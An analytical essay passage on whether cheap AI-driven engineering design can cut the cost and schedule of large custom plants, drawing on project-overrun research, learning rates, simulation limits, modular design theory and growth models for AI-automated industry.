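In *New feature makes the case for speed and modularity in projects*, an article from Britain's Association for Project Management, Flyvbjerg attributes these results to how people learn. He argues that people learn well by repetition but are very bad at getting things right the first time, so technology has to adapt to human behavior. He doesn't test this claim, and the overrun data can't isolate the effect of repetition, because solar farms are also simpler than reactors and much quicker to build.

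The claim is about human designers and may not apply to AI designers. Today's AI systems are also bad at getting things right the first time. The agent that enlarged the ammonia plant, for instance, left 36 pipes too narrow. That mistake cost very little to correct because it existed only in a file, whereas a poor first attempt is expensive if somebody builds it.

Unlike an engineer, a language model that has designed ten plants is no better at the eleventh unless someone writes the lessons down for it or trains it on them. The model can then apply those lessons to every later design, whereas a company loses an engineer's experience when the engineer retires.

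All this applies much less to construction than to design, since welders and pipefitters still learn by repetition. Slow construction also adds risk. Saïd Business School's *'Make Megaprojects More Modular' is featured as Harvard Business Review's Spotlight article* gives Flyvbjerg's example of a once-a-century pandemic, which has a 10 to 15 percent chance of hitting a project that takes 10 to 15 years and a 3 percent chance of hitting one that takes three. A better design lowers that risk only if crews can build it faster.

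### A museum that existed first on a computer

Some of Flyvbjerg's own success stories are one-off projects. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *What's my Lego?* compares the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, designed by Frank Gehry, with the renovation of a small kitchen in Brooklyn. The museum opened on schedule and slightly under budget. The kitchen took eight times as long as planned and went almost 400 percent over budget.

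They conclude that successful teams plan slowly and build fast. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric project, also warns that shortening the planning phase leads to failure, although it finds that one-off projects perform worse. Cheap engineering would let an owner get several years' worth of planning without waiting several years.

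Gehry's office planned the museum with CATIA, a program the French company Dassault had developed for designing aircraft. Metropolis' *Rick Smith Joins Frank Gehry* describes how Smith, who ran the software, printed slices through the digital model, which model builders used as templates for a physical model. Gehry changed that model by hand, and Smith entered the changes into the computer. They repeated these steps until Gehry had the shape he wanted. Dassault Systèmes' *How Frank Gehry Delivers On Time and On Budget* says the team spent two years working through every detail this way, though Dassault sells the software and has a reason to praise it.

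Dezeen's *Frank Gehry's Guggenheim Museum Bilbao is "the greatest building of our time"* explains that the architects also used the digital model to show contractors how to build the curved surfaces. The museum cost about $89 million, which Archinect's *Frank Gehry gives Harvard Business Review a masterclass in delivering on time* says was $3 million under budget.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the software. Archiseek's *Museo Guggenheim Bilbao, Bilbao, Spain* (2009) lists three reasons Gehry gave for the result. He kept politicians and businesses from interfering with the design, had a detailed and realistic cost estimate before going ahead, and used CATIA while working closely with the building trades. In APM's *The Guggenheim effect*, Flyvbjerg adds that the client had enough money and stayed in office for a long time. AI could provide the digital model and much of the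 estimate, but it can't keep a client in office. The museum is also a single case that Flyvbjerg and Gardner picked because it went well. In their database, only 8.5 percent of projects finish both on time and on budget.

A museum is also easier to judge from a model than a chemical plant is. Gehry could look at each version and decide whether he liked it, and contractors could see whether they could build it, but nobody can tell by looking at a model whether a catalyst will last.

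Flyvbjerg and Gardner's other example, the film studio Pixar, is closer to trial and error. Pixar makes rough versions of a film from storyboards and temporary voices, shows them to colleagues, revises the story, and tries again. Each trial is cheap, but the viewers are real people who can be bored by a scene the director was sure would work. Engineers who simulate a plant have no such outside check, because if the equations are wrong, the simulation is wrong in the same way as the design.

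Suppose simulated trials were as good as real ones. If AI cut a full pass through a plant's design to 10 weeks and simulated testing took 3, engineers could finish eight versions in the two years that one design used to take. In the trial-and-error model of McNerney and colleagues, with a learning rate of about 20 percent, the eighth version would cost about half as much as the first. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the model's slow early period, but if it is even partly right, the builder of a single plant could get savings that used to require building several.

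### Complexity and the need to customize

Malhotra and Schmidt give good reasons to doubt that simulated trials are good enough to replace built copies. Their review of published learning rates, *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), explains those rates by design complexity and the need for customization.

Complexity depends on how many components there are and especially on how they interact. In the interview with Roberts, Schmidt suggests testing for it by asking whether changing one component means you have to change others, and whether you know how. A phone works with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart unless engineers change much of the rest. The need for customization is how much the design has to vary with the site, the user or the local rules.

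Each property has three levels, which gives nine combinations. Malhotra and Schmidt sort these into three types.

| Type | Design | Customization | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | Standardized | Solar modules, LEDs |
| 2 | At most design-intensive | At most mass-customized | Wind turbines, electric cars, rooftop solar systems |
| 3 | Complex, customized or both | | Nuclear plants, biomass plants, building retrofits |

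Schmidt thinks the types can distinguish a technology with a learning rate of 10 or 12 percent from one with a rate of 20 or 25 percent, but he doesn't claim that they predict exact rates. *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) applies the idea to machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It gives each component the learning rate of mature technologies with similar complexity and customization needs. Other forecasts had often assumed that the whole machine would have the same learning rate as a solar module, which Schmidt finds absurd.

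Complexity and customization both make simulated trials less useful. IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) summarizes the argument. Complex technologies are extremely difficult to simulate or test in a laboratory, so engineers refine them slowly, using data from operating plants. When technologies are customized, much of what engineers learn at one site doesn't apply at the next. The design of a biomass plant, for instance, depends on its fuel, and a boiler that works well on wood chips may work badly on straw.

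Malhotra and Schmidt have since pointed out that a solar module is a simple product but takes hundreds of steps to make, and manufacturers can improve each step while the line keeps running. Schmidt contrasts the module with a stone axe, which is simple to make as well as to use and so leaves little to improve. A large plant that crews assemble on site has no production line to improve in this way, however many times engineers redesign the plant in software.

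### Which problem cheap engineering solves

Cheap engineering helps most with customization. If redesigning a boiler for a new fuel takes a few days and costs almost nothing, it is no longer much of an obstacle. AI may also apply lessons from one plant to very different ones, which people do badly. For example, if high-chlorine straw corrodes one boiler, an AI system with records from many plants could warn the designers of a plant on another continent that burns a different high-chlorine crop.

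This works only if someone has measured the fuel and is willing to share the result. Malhotra and Schmidt propose shared databases of fuel properties and detailed geological maps, which would suit an AI designer well. But Malhotra points out that private companies stop sharing what they know once a technology is close to making money. An AI company that designs plants for many customers might see all their data, though the customers would probably forbid it to use one plant's records for a competitor.

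Cheap engineering also helps with some of the complexity. When a turbine gets longer blades, engineers know the physics of the loads on the tower, and the obstacle is recalculating everything, which AI can do. AI can't do much about an interaction that nobody knows exists, such as an impurity that slowly builds up in a recycle stream and poisons a catalyst. Nuclear plants and carbon capture are probably slowed by both kinds of complexity, but nobody has measured the proportions.

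Geothermal power, which uses underground heat, shows how much can depend on missing physical data. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) listed all 514 plants built since 1950 and found costs for 206. They estimate a worldwide learning rate of minus 20 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from minus 41 to minus 3 percent. For the United States they estimate plus 18 percent, but are only 70 percent confident that the rate is positive.

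Part of the worldwide increase occurred because developers used the hottest and shallowest sites first, which is unrelated to learning. But the 51 experts Mueller and colleagues interviewed also described lessons from one project that don't apply to others. Rock, water chemistry and temperature differ between reservoirs, and one expert said developers learn very little from other projects unless they are next door. Another said a drilling crew needs two years to become fully effective. American projects had more uniform geology and could hire people from the oil and gas industry.

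AI could get more out of seismic surveys and old drilling records, and it could redesign the surface plant for each reservoir, but someone would still have to drill to find out how easily water flows through the rock. Engineers can sometimes avoid needing this information by building more. A closed-loop geothermal plant circulates its own fluid through sealed wells and doesn't need natural underground water, but it takes more than ten times as much drilling. Early sulfur-removal plants similarly had spare absorbers to make up for what engineers didn't know.

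### Where simulation works and where it fails

Engineers trust simulation most for structures. The behavior of steel and aluminum under load is well known, and a computer can divide a structure into small pieces and calculate the stress in each. Few industries have better models or more experience with them than aircraft manufacturing, but aircraft makers still break a wing to check their calculations. In 2006, Airbus bent the wing of an A380 airliner until it broke, just short of the required load but within about 3 percent of it. Airbus took the result as evidence that its computer models were accurate, but had to reinforce the wing slightly.

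The A380 also shows that a digital model can fail even when its physics is right. Airbus's German and French teams used different versions of CATIA, the program Gehry had used for his museum, and wiring made in Germany didn't fit the aircraft. This helped delay the airliner by about two years. Flyvbjerg's list of the five worst projects, reprinted by Saïd Business School, includes the A380.

Simulation is much less reliable when engineers scale up a new chemical process. A vessel ten times as wide as the one in the laboratory holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the wall area. Each liter therefore has a tenth as much wall to lose heat through, so a reaction that stayed cool in the laboratory may overheat. Mixing also changes with size. Engineers can calculate both effects if they know how fast the reaction runs at each temperature and what by-products it makes, but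 for a new process they often learn this only by running it at an intermediate size.

Solids are harder to simulate than liquids. Simulators can describe a liquid with a few measured properties, such as density and viscosity. A powder may flow out of a hopper or form an arch over the outlet, depending on its moisture, the shape of its grains and how long it has been sitting. In the 1980s Edward Merrow, then at the RAND Corporation, found that new plants that handled solids fell much further short of their planned output than plants that handled only liquids and gases.

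A more recent example is the plant that the joint venture POET-DSM opened in Iowa in 2014, which was meant to make 20 million gallons of ethanol a year from corn stalks, leaves and cobs. POET had already run a pilot plant for years, but the venture did not announce until late 2017 that it had solved its problems with pretreatment, the step that breaks down the stalks so that enzymes can reach the sugar. Two years later it stopped commercial production and blamed federal biofuel policy. Baled stalks vary with the weather and bring soil with them, and a designer in 2012 could have simulated many versions of the plant without learning how the bales would behave.

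### Choosing the best of a thousand simulated plants

Detailed simulations of a whole plant are slow, so researchers train AI models, called surrogate models, to imitate them. A surrogate learns from thousands of runs of the original simulator and then produces nearly the same results in a fraction of a second, so engineers can practically compare a very large number of designs.

Developers usually report a surrogate's error against the simulator it imitates. A surrogate with a reported error of 1 percent is within 1 percent of the simulator, which may itself be 20 percent off for a real plant. Training on measurements from real plants avoids this, but operators keep temperatures and pressures close to their targets, so the records contain little about other conditions. A custom plant is likely to run under conditions that no earlier plant did.

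A rough calculation shows how much such errors matter. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 designs for a plant, and their true costs average $1,000 million with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The simulation estimates each cost with a random error that has the same standard deviation, and the owner builds the design with the lowest estimated cost.

| Method | Expected cost of the chosen design in the test | Expected true cost |
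|---|---|---|
| 1,000 designs, perfect simulation | $838m | $838m |
| 1,000 designs, simulation with 5% error | $771m | $885m |
| 10 designs, all built and measured | $923m | $923m |

Choosing a design with the flawed simulation still gives a cheaper plant than building ten different designs and keeping the best, and would until the simulation's typical error reached about 9 percent. Since nobody would build ten refineries to find the cheapest, this is a strong argument for large custom plants.

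But the owner expects to pay $771 million and actually pays $885 million, an overrun of about 15 percent. This happens even though nobody has made a mistake on site, because the design that looks cheapest out of a thousand is usually one whose cost the simulation underestimated. Part of the overrun in Flyvbjerg's database may have the same cause, since owners also tend to pick the proposal with the most favorable estimate. A company that chooses among simulated designs should therefore add to the chosen design's predicted cost before it approves a budget.

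The calculation is too favorable to simulation because it treats errors as random, and real errors seldom are. For example, the simulator that Laub and colleagues used had no data on one mixture that distillation can't fully separate. An AI searching for the cheapest plant with that simulator would tend to pick designs that rely on the impossible separation, because they would look cheap. The more designs it searched, the more likely it would be to pick one of these.

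Engineers can guard against this by physically testing the doubtful steps before they build the plant. If the best designs all depend on one unusual separation, they can test it in a small laboratory column and simulate the rest of the plant. For a process as familiar as ammonia production, a few such tests might be enough. A plant with a new catalyst would need longer testing, because it is hard to tell after two weeks whether a catalyst will last the required two years.

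## Standard modules in custom arrangements

Manufacturers can standardize a plant's parts and the way they connect, while software works out a different arrangement for each site. Repeated production makes the parts cheaper, and the plant still fits its location. A builder who uses only tested parts also has much less left to test in each new plant.

Shipping containers are an example of standard modules in custom arrangements. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg, 2023) recounts how dockworkers loaded cargo one item at a time until the 1950s, when the shipper Malcolm McLean proposed identical steel boxes that ships, trains and trucks could all carry. Ships have since grown much larger, and customers can put almost anything in the boxes.

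A small set of parts can produce a huge number of arrangements. *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations* (Lee and Kang, 2025) mentions that Ford's system of options allowed more than 3.8 million vehicle configurations. With 22 yes-or-no choices, there would be about 4.2 million. Nobody could build and test each one, so a manufacturer has to rely on tests of the parts and on rules about which parts go together.

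### How software arranges tested modules

*Engineering as Code* (Song, 2026) describes how custom arrangements of standard modules could work for racks of telecom equipment. The design is a set of text files, which an engineer or an AI agent can write.

1. Engineers fix the interfaces. Each part has a list of its connections, and a separate file says which parts should fit together and on what conditions. This matters for checking. Ordinary software for detecting clashes reports an error whenever a pipe passes through a wall, because it can't tell whether the pipe is supposed to be there.
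2. They build a catalog of parts. One entry is a Dell server that takes up two slots in a rack and uses up to 600 watts.
3. Software or an engineer chooses parts and gives each one a position. The positions have their own file, so moving a server doesn't change its description.
4. A program checks the whole arrangement, because parts that each pass can still fail together. A rack with 42 slots has room for 21 of these servers, but if its power unit supplies 10 kilowatts, it can run only 16.

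Song's program checks a rack against 64 rules in less than 0.2 seconds, and Song reports that it caught every planted violation. It may still miss others, since Schweidtmann's checks on the ammonia plant caught every fault he planted but then missed many that he hadn't. Engineers can waive a rule for an unusual site, but the waiver stays on record and requires extra verification, such as a detailed simulation.

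The program can't yet route pipes or cables, which would be a serious gap when designing a chemical plant. Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose something similar for such plants as part of Plant-as-Code. Each supplier's module would have its own folder in the plant's files, with its interfaces described in a standard format. Engineers could import standard equipment the way programmers import code libraries.

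This approach could save a lot of checking. In the earlier example, a custom plant still needed 30,000 hours of checking after AI had made drafting free. If 20,000 of those hours are spent checking the insides of modules, a new arrangement of approved modules needs only 10,000. This split is also invented, and the real one depends on how strongly the modules affect one another.

### Design rules

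The main theory of modular design comes from Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the computer industry. They distinguish visible design rules, which everyone has to follow, from hidden choices, which concern only the maker of one module (Langlois, *Modularity in Technology, Organization, and Society*, 1999).

- The architecture lists the modules and what each one does.
- The interfaces specify how modules fit together and communicate.
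- The standards are tests of whether a module follows the rules and how well it performs.

In a chemical plant, the architecture might include a cooling module. The interface would specify its pipe connections, pressure and flow, and the standards would define how to test it before it leaves the factory. The maker could then change the pump inside without anyone else's approval.

The main benefit is that engineers can keep the modules that improve and reject the rest. Suppose a plant has N modules and engineers try one new version of each. Each new version changes the plant's value by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. If the changes are independent and normally distributed,

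expected gain from choosing module by module ≈ 0.4 × σ × N

expected gain from choosing between whole plants ≈ 0.4 × σ × √N

Accepting or rejecting all the changes together gains less because good and bad changes partly cancel out. With 16 modules, deciding on each module separately gains four times as much. Baldwin recalls a thought experiment based on IBM's System/360 computer in which the modular version was worth at least 25 times as much as an integrated one.

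Baldwin admits, however, that companies hardly ever used the formulas, partly because nobody could estimate σ. The history of the System/360 is more convincing, although Baldwin acknowledges that it is only one case. Once IBM had standardized the connections between the computer's parts, other companies began selling parts that plugged into it. By 1980, more than 200 firms had entered the industry, and 80 percent of them made modules rather than whole systems.

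Writing the rules is expensive. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) therefore subtracts the cost of creating the architecture from the value of the modules. Designers must understand the whole system before they can divide it, and fix the interfaces in advance. If they get an interface wrong, they may not find out until the finished modules work badly together. Langlois adds that in stable conditions the expense may not be worthwhile. Henry Ford's tightly integrated Model T production worked very well until the market changed in the 1920s and Ford couldn't adapt as well as General Motors.

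Cheap AI design labor could greatly reduce the cost of writing the rules. To find good places to divide a system, engineers have to trace which decisions depend on which others, usually by interviewing the people who make them. According to Baldwin, most companies don't think this is worth the expense and wait for the dependencies to show up as errors. If the design files already link each item to the information it came from, an AI system could find many of the dependencies without interviewing anyone.

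But AI also weakens some of the reasons to use modules. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) say that engineers use them to make complexity manageable, to let teams work in parallel and to prepare for an uncertain future. Managing complexity and coordinating teams are hard mainly because people can read and remember only so much. When IBM developed the System/360's operating system, the project manager wanted every programmer to have the full documentation. Within six months it was five feet thick, and about 150 pages changed each day. An AI system could read those pages in minutes, so it would have less need for rules that hide one module's details from another.

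An AI system could design an integrated plant without fixed interfaces and fit it more closely to its site, which might work better than an arrangement of standard modules. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) summarizes the usual view that modular designs are preferable when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. If AI takes over most design work, the case for modules will depend more on the advantages of building and testing them in a factory.

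### Performance lost to interfaces

Computers may be a misleading model for industrial plants. Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, compares the effort needed to design three products.

| Product | Parts | Design effort |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | 3 million | About 900 person-years |
| Car | 10,000 | 3,000–6,000 person-years |
| Airplane | 3 million | About 25,000 person-years |

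Chip designers test a few basic components thoroughly and then combine them by the million. This works because a component behaves the same way in a chip as it does alone. Chips use so little power that small errors disappear. For example, a circuit might treat anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as zero.

In machines that carry a lot of power, parts can behave differently once connected, as a turbine does when it drives a propeller, so engineers have to check them again. Errors can also be dangerous, since a slightly unbalanced jet engine rotor may break apart. Whitney argues that swapping one module for another can require retesting the whole system, and that this comes from physics rather than from poor design tools. Better simulation would reduce the number of tests, but only where engineers already understand how the parts interact.

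Interfaces also take up space and add weight. The casing of a car's automatic transmission holds the gears in position, contains the oil, carries loads and reduces noise. Using a separate part for each job would make the transmission bigger and heavier. Extra weight matters a lot in an aircraft but much less in a chemical plant, which can tolerate a few extra tonnes of steel. However, a pressure change in one unit of a chemical plant can upset the next. Engineers can put a storage tank between the two, but the tank costs money and may hold something dangerous.

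Standard parts are often larger than a customer needs, because the customer has to buy the next size up. Lee and Kang use software to reduce this waste for industrial robots. The software finds the best design for each task, sorts the designs into groups and assigns one design to each group. With fewer groups, each design has longer production runs, but more robots are stronger than their tasks require.

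A rough calculation shows the tradeoff for a module such as a cooling unit. Suppose that customers need sizes across a tenfold range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that cost follows the 0.6 rule.

| Sizes in the catalog | Average extra cost from oversizing |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 4% |

Cheap design labor makes it affordable to offer more sizes, but each size then has a shorter production run. Going from five sizes to ten lowers cost by about 7 percent through better fit. It also halves the number of units made in each size, which raises cost by 25 percent at a 20 percent learning rate, or by 5 percent at a 5 percent rate. Ten sizes are therefore cheaper when learning is slow, and five when it is fast. This assumes that a factory learns nothing about one size from making another, so in practice ten sizes would do somewhat better than this comparison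 suggests.

### Modular and site-built process plants

Companies already build some chemical plants from modules. AIChE's *Consider Modular Plant Design* (2017) describes steel frames, called skids, that arrive with the equipment, pipes, instruments and wiring already mounted. Crews then only have to set up and connect the frames.

These frames have to survive lifting and transport, so they usually need more steel than the same equipment would if built on site. NAOCON's *Economic Schedule Trade Offs in Modular vs Stick Built Execution* lists early engineering, steel reinforcement and transport as the usual extra costs. In return, work moves from the site to a fabrication yard, where conditions are more predictable. The yard can also build the modules while site crews lay the foundations.

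Not every modular plant needs extra steel. AIChE's *Sustainable Delivery of Modular Process Plant Projects* describes a plant that heats biomass to break it down. The frame around its equipment also supports the building's walls, which reduces the total steel and concrete needed. But because this frame has two functions, it is less modular in Whitney's sense than a separate frame and building.

A supplier told Chemical Engineering that a small, complete modular process unit typically takes eight to nine months from order to delivery, including all design work. Results for larger projects are less encouraging. A 2015 study by Marton and Schroth, summarized in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, found that modular projects needed fewer hours of work on site but were, on average, no faster than site-built projects, which were generally more cost-effective. Results varied widely among the modular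 projects.

This comparison may be unfair to modules, because owners tend to choose them for difficult sites. The Construction Industry Institute's *Industrial Modularization* notes that industry has been slow to use modules heavily except in extreme conditions. A modular plant in the Arctic could do no better than the average site-built plant and still be much cheaper than one built on site there.

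Planners seem to expect more from modules than Marton and Schroth found. NAOCON's *Modularization vs. Stick Built Readiness Strategy* gives typical allowances for unexpected costs of 5 to 10 percent for modular projects and 10 to 20 percent for site-built ones. On a $1 billion plant, the modular allowance is $50 million to $100 million smaller, which could pay for a lot of steel and transport. But if modular projects vary as widely as Marton and Schroth found, the smaller allowance may be too small.

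Cheap engineering could improve these results. Modules have to fit together when they arrive, so engineers must finish much of the design before fabrication begins, and a late change in one module can affect others that a yard has already built. AI could complete and check the drawings earlier, which would probably help more than saving money on the extra engineering.

### Scarce site labor, and robots that make it cheap

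Schweidtmann and Demeyer predict that once engineers can produce and check designs quickly, construction will become the bottleneck. They expect engineers to then put more effort into making plants faster and cheaper to build, for instance by using modules made off site. They offer no data for this, but it makes economic sense. If design costs almost nothing while welding on site costs as much as before, a company should spend many extra hours on design to save even one hour of welding.

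An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the price of labor. Suppose a site-built plant costs $1,000 million, including $100 million for engineering and $300 million for labor on site. A modular version needs 20 percent more engineering and an extra $50 million for steel and transport, but it moves half of the site work to a yard, where that work costs 60 percent as much.

| Prices | Extra engineering, steel and transport | Labor savings | Modular plant |
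|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $70m | $60m | $10m more expensive |
| Design 90% cheaper | $52m | $60m | $8m cheaper |
| Design 90% cheaper, site labor 50% more expensive | $52m | $135m | $83m cheaper |
| Design 90% cheaper, yard labor 80% cheaper | $52m | $132m | $80m cheaper |
| Design 90% cheaper, site and yard labor both 80% cheaper | $52m | $12m | $40m more expensive |

Cheap design alone improves the modular plant's relative cost by only $18 million. That is enough to make it the cheaper option here, but construction labor prices have a much larger effect. If AI leads companies to start many more projects, welders and pipefitters will probably become scarcer and more expensive, and modules will save more money.

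Robots could at first increase this advantage, because a fabrication yard is more orderly than a construction site and robots may well become useful there sooner. But if they later make site labor just as cheap, moving work to a yard saves little, and the modular plant still needs the extra steel and transport. In the example, site-built plants become cheaper again once labor costs in both places have fallen by about 13 percent. Robots would also make steel frames cheaper, but even if the extra steel and transport cost half as much, the modular plant in the last row would cost $15 million more than the site-built one.

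Some advantages of modules don't depend on wages. A factory can test a module before shipping it, and a yard can build modules while the site is being prepared. At 8 percent interest, finishing a $1,000 million plant six months earlier saves up to $40 million, which would cancel the disadvantage in the last row. Robots on site might work quickly enough to remove that time advantage too. Companies might then use modules only where they want to replace parts later or reuse an approved design.

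### Nevada, Madrid and data centers

Three well-known projects show different ways to combine standard and custom work.

| Project | Standard | Custom | Main claim and its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Nevada battery factory | A small factory, repeated as a block | The connections between blocks, and probably the machines inside | Batteries within a year of the announcement (Flyvbjerg) |
| Madrid metro, 1995–2003 | Station design, tunneling method and proven equipment | Routes and work to suit the ground | Half the usual cost and twice the speed (Flyvbjerg) |
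| AI data centers based on NVIDIA's blueprint | Computing, power and cooling units | Site layout, grid connection and cooling for the climate | Faster construction (NVIDIA) |

Flyvbjerg describes Tesla's Nevada factory, which was unfinished when he wrote about it, as a row of small factories. Tesla would get one working, build another beside it and connect the two, and it planned to continue until there were 21 blocks. Early blocks could earn money while construction continued. Batteries reportedly came out within a year, but these were probably packs assembled from cells made elsewhere, because Tesla chose the site in September 2014 and began mass-producing cells there only in January 2017.

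The Madrid metro is better evidence because the work was complete. The city added 131 kilometers of line and 76 stations in two four-year stages. All the stations shared one simple design. Managers worked out how much tunnel one machine and its crew could dig, usually 3 to 6 kilometers in 200 to 400 days, and hired enough crews to meet the schedule. At times six machines were digging at once.

The comparison with the industry average comes from Flyvbjerg. It can't show how much of the saving came from repeating the station design, because Madrid also avoided new technology and tunneling costs depend heavily on the ground. Saïd Business School gives the same account, but as Flyvbjerg's advice to project planners, so it isn't independent support. Most of the work took place on site, so Madrid saved through a repeated design and experienced crews rather than through factory labor. Cheap robots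 on site would therefore reduce Madrid's advantage less than that of a plant made of factory-built modules.

Data centers are the closest current example of software arranging standard modules. In October 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA announced Omniverse DSX, a blueprint for very large AI data centers. A developer combines digital models of equipment from several suppliers and simulates the building's power and cooling before construction. Suppliers can then deliver some sections prefabricated. NVIDIA says this shortens construction, but it sells the chips for these buildings, and only a comparison with finished data centers could confirm the claim.

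Data centers suit this approach better than chemical plants do. The racks' power and cooling demands are mostly additive, so a program can check them with simple sums. In a chemical plant, the output of one module is often the input of the next, and recycle streams carry some of it back. Heat can still cause problems in a data center when powerful racks stand close together. Song's result for the 64 rules also comes from a telecom rack deployment, so it is weak evidence of how well such checks would work for a whole building.

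## Lead times and the growth rate of an AI-directed industry

If robots can build factories that make more robots, industry can grow without hiring anyone. How fast it grows then depends partly on how long each new plant takes to start producing, so the choice between small units and large plants affects forecasts for the whole economy.

### Three stages of growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how industry could expand once AI can do all cognitive work. In its scenario, AI first directs human laborers. Robots then replace them, and robot factories build more robot factories. Eventually, atomic-scale machines can build almost anything.

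Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough guesses: real-time advice makes workers about twice as productive, better planning makes firms three times as productive, and the manual workforce doubles as office workers move into manual jobs. In a forum version of the essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, they expect this within a few years.

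The guess for firms looks high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller figure in part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, which would raise the average plant's productivity by roughly 12 percent. Twice as many workers would also need more machines, so most of a tenfold increase would probably require new plants.

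Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for the robot stage in two ways. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about half of its physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI could make doubling two to four times faster, so they settle on a year or less.

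The other way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But its price spreads the factory's cost over many years of production. If that period is normally ten years and the factory has to pay for itself in one, the factory's cost per robot rises tenfold. Allowing for this and for the expense of building quickly, Davidson and Hadshar get one to two years. They then shorten this to about a year because AI would also do the office work involved in making robots. They give this method less weight.

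Davidson and Hadshar call their essay a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They put the doubling time at about a year in the main text, but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix. They expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper, perhaps until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can. How quickly robots become cheaper depends on how much AI learns from each unit, a question Davidson debated with the reader who raised the rope bridge. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and hold growth back.

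### What input-output tables imply

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and machines. For every good, the calculation requires that

output = amount used up in production + amount replacing worn-out capital + amount added to new capital

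Binder finds the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together as fast as possible. In part 1 of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery rises from 1 percent of output today to 17 percent in this mix, and construction rises from 5 to 20 percent.

The result is a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years when construction delays are included. This assumes that machines can do all the necessary work, owners reinvest everything they produce, and production methods stay as they were in 2017. Part 1 of the series shows how growth slows as Binder adds costs, assuming every plant runs around the clock except for realistic downtime.

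| Cost added to those above | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labor is free) | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Waiting for buildings and equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These are continuous growth rates, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate.

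Binder considers the estimate conservative because it assumes no new technology beyond automation. In part 3 he lets production methods change and gets a central range of four to eight months. But the calculation applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

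Trammell and Korinek also conclude from economic theory that self-reproducing machines would dramatically raise growth. Neither result shows that such machines are coming. A forum member who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about its likelihood. That seems fair, since Binder assumes full automation and doesn't predict when it will happen. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 economic indicators and finds no decisive evidence yet that growth is taking off.

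### New factories and the first million robots

The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate how quickly production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that people still run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build other robots.

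With unlimited funding, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months, which saves time mainly in the West. Until the new capacity opens, production can't rise much above its current trend.

If the demand arrives at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but they warn of wide error bars. The scarcest components are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

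The historical cases show how much the type of plant matters. During the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding. In the Ukraine war, production of small attack drones began in workshops and rose to more than 2 million a year. Drones are also much simpler to make than synthetic rubber, so the smaller size of the workshops doesn't explain the whole difference.

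### The growth equation

In part 3, Binder uses a simple equation to show how waiting slows growth. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and owners reinvest all of it. New capital starts producing only after a lead time of L years. The capital that starts up today is therefore what industry made L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is the growth rate. That gives

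g = a × e^(−gL)

Because g is on both sides, the equation has to be solved by trial or by computer. The results below use a = 0.7, which is close to Binder's rate before delays.

| Lead time (L) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.60 | 1.15 years |
| 1 year | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| 5 years | 0.23 | 3.1 years |

L is the average time that capital waits. Owners pay for a plant gradually, so Binder sets L at about half the construction time, or about 2.5 years for a plant that takes five years to build. An industry made up entirely of such plants would double every 2.2 years. After ten years it would be about 24 times its original size, while an industry with three-month lead times would be about 400 times its original size.

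In the equation, halving the cost of capital doubles a, which makes growth 78 percent faster when the lead time L is three months but only 35 percent faster when it is five years. The savings from building large therefore speed up growth least where lead times are longest.

Slow construction has a milder effect in a real economy because it mixes slow-to-build structures with quicker machines. In Binder's full calculation, if the wait for equipment is about five weeks, lengthening the average wait for structures from three months to two years raises the doubling time from about 12 months to 17.

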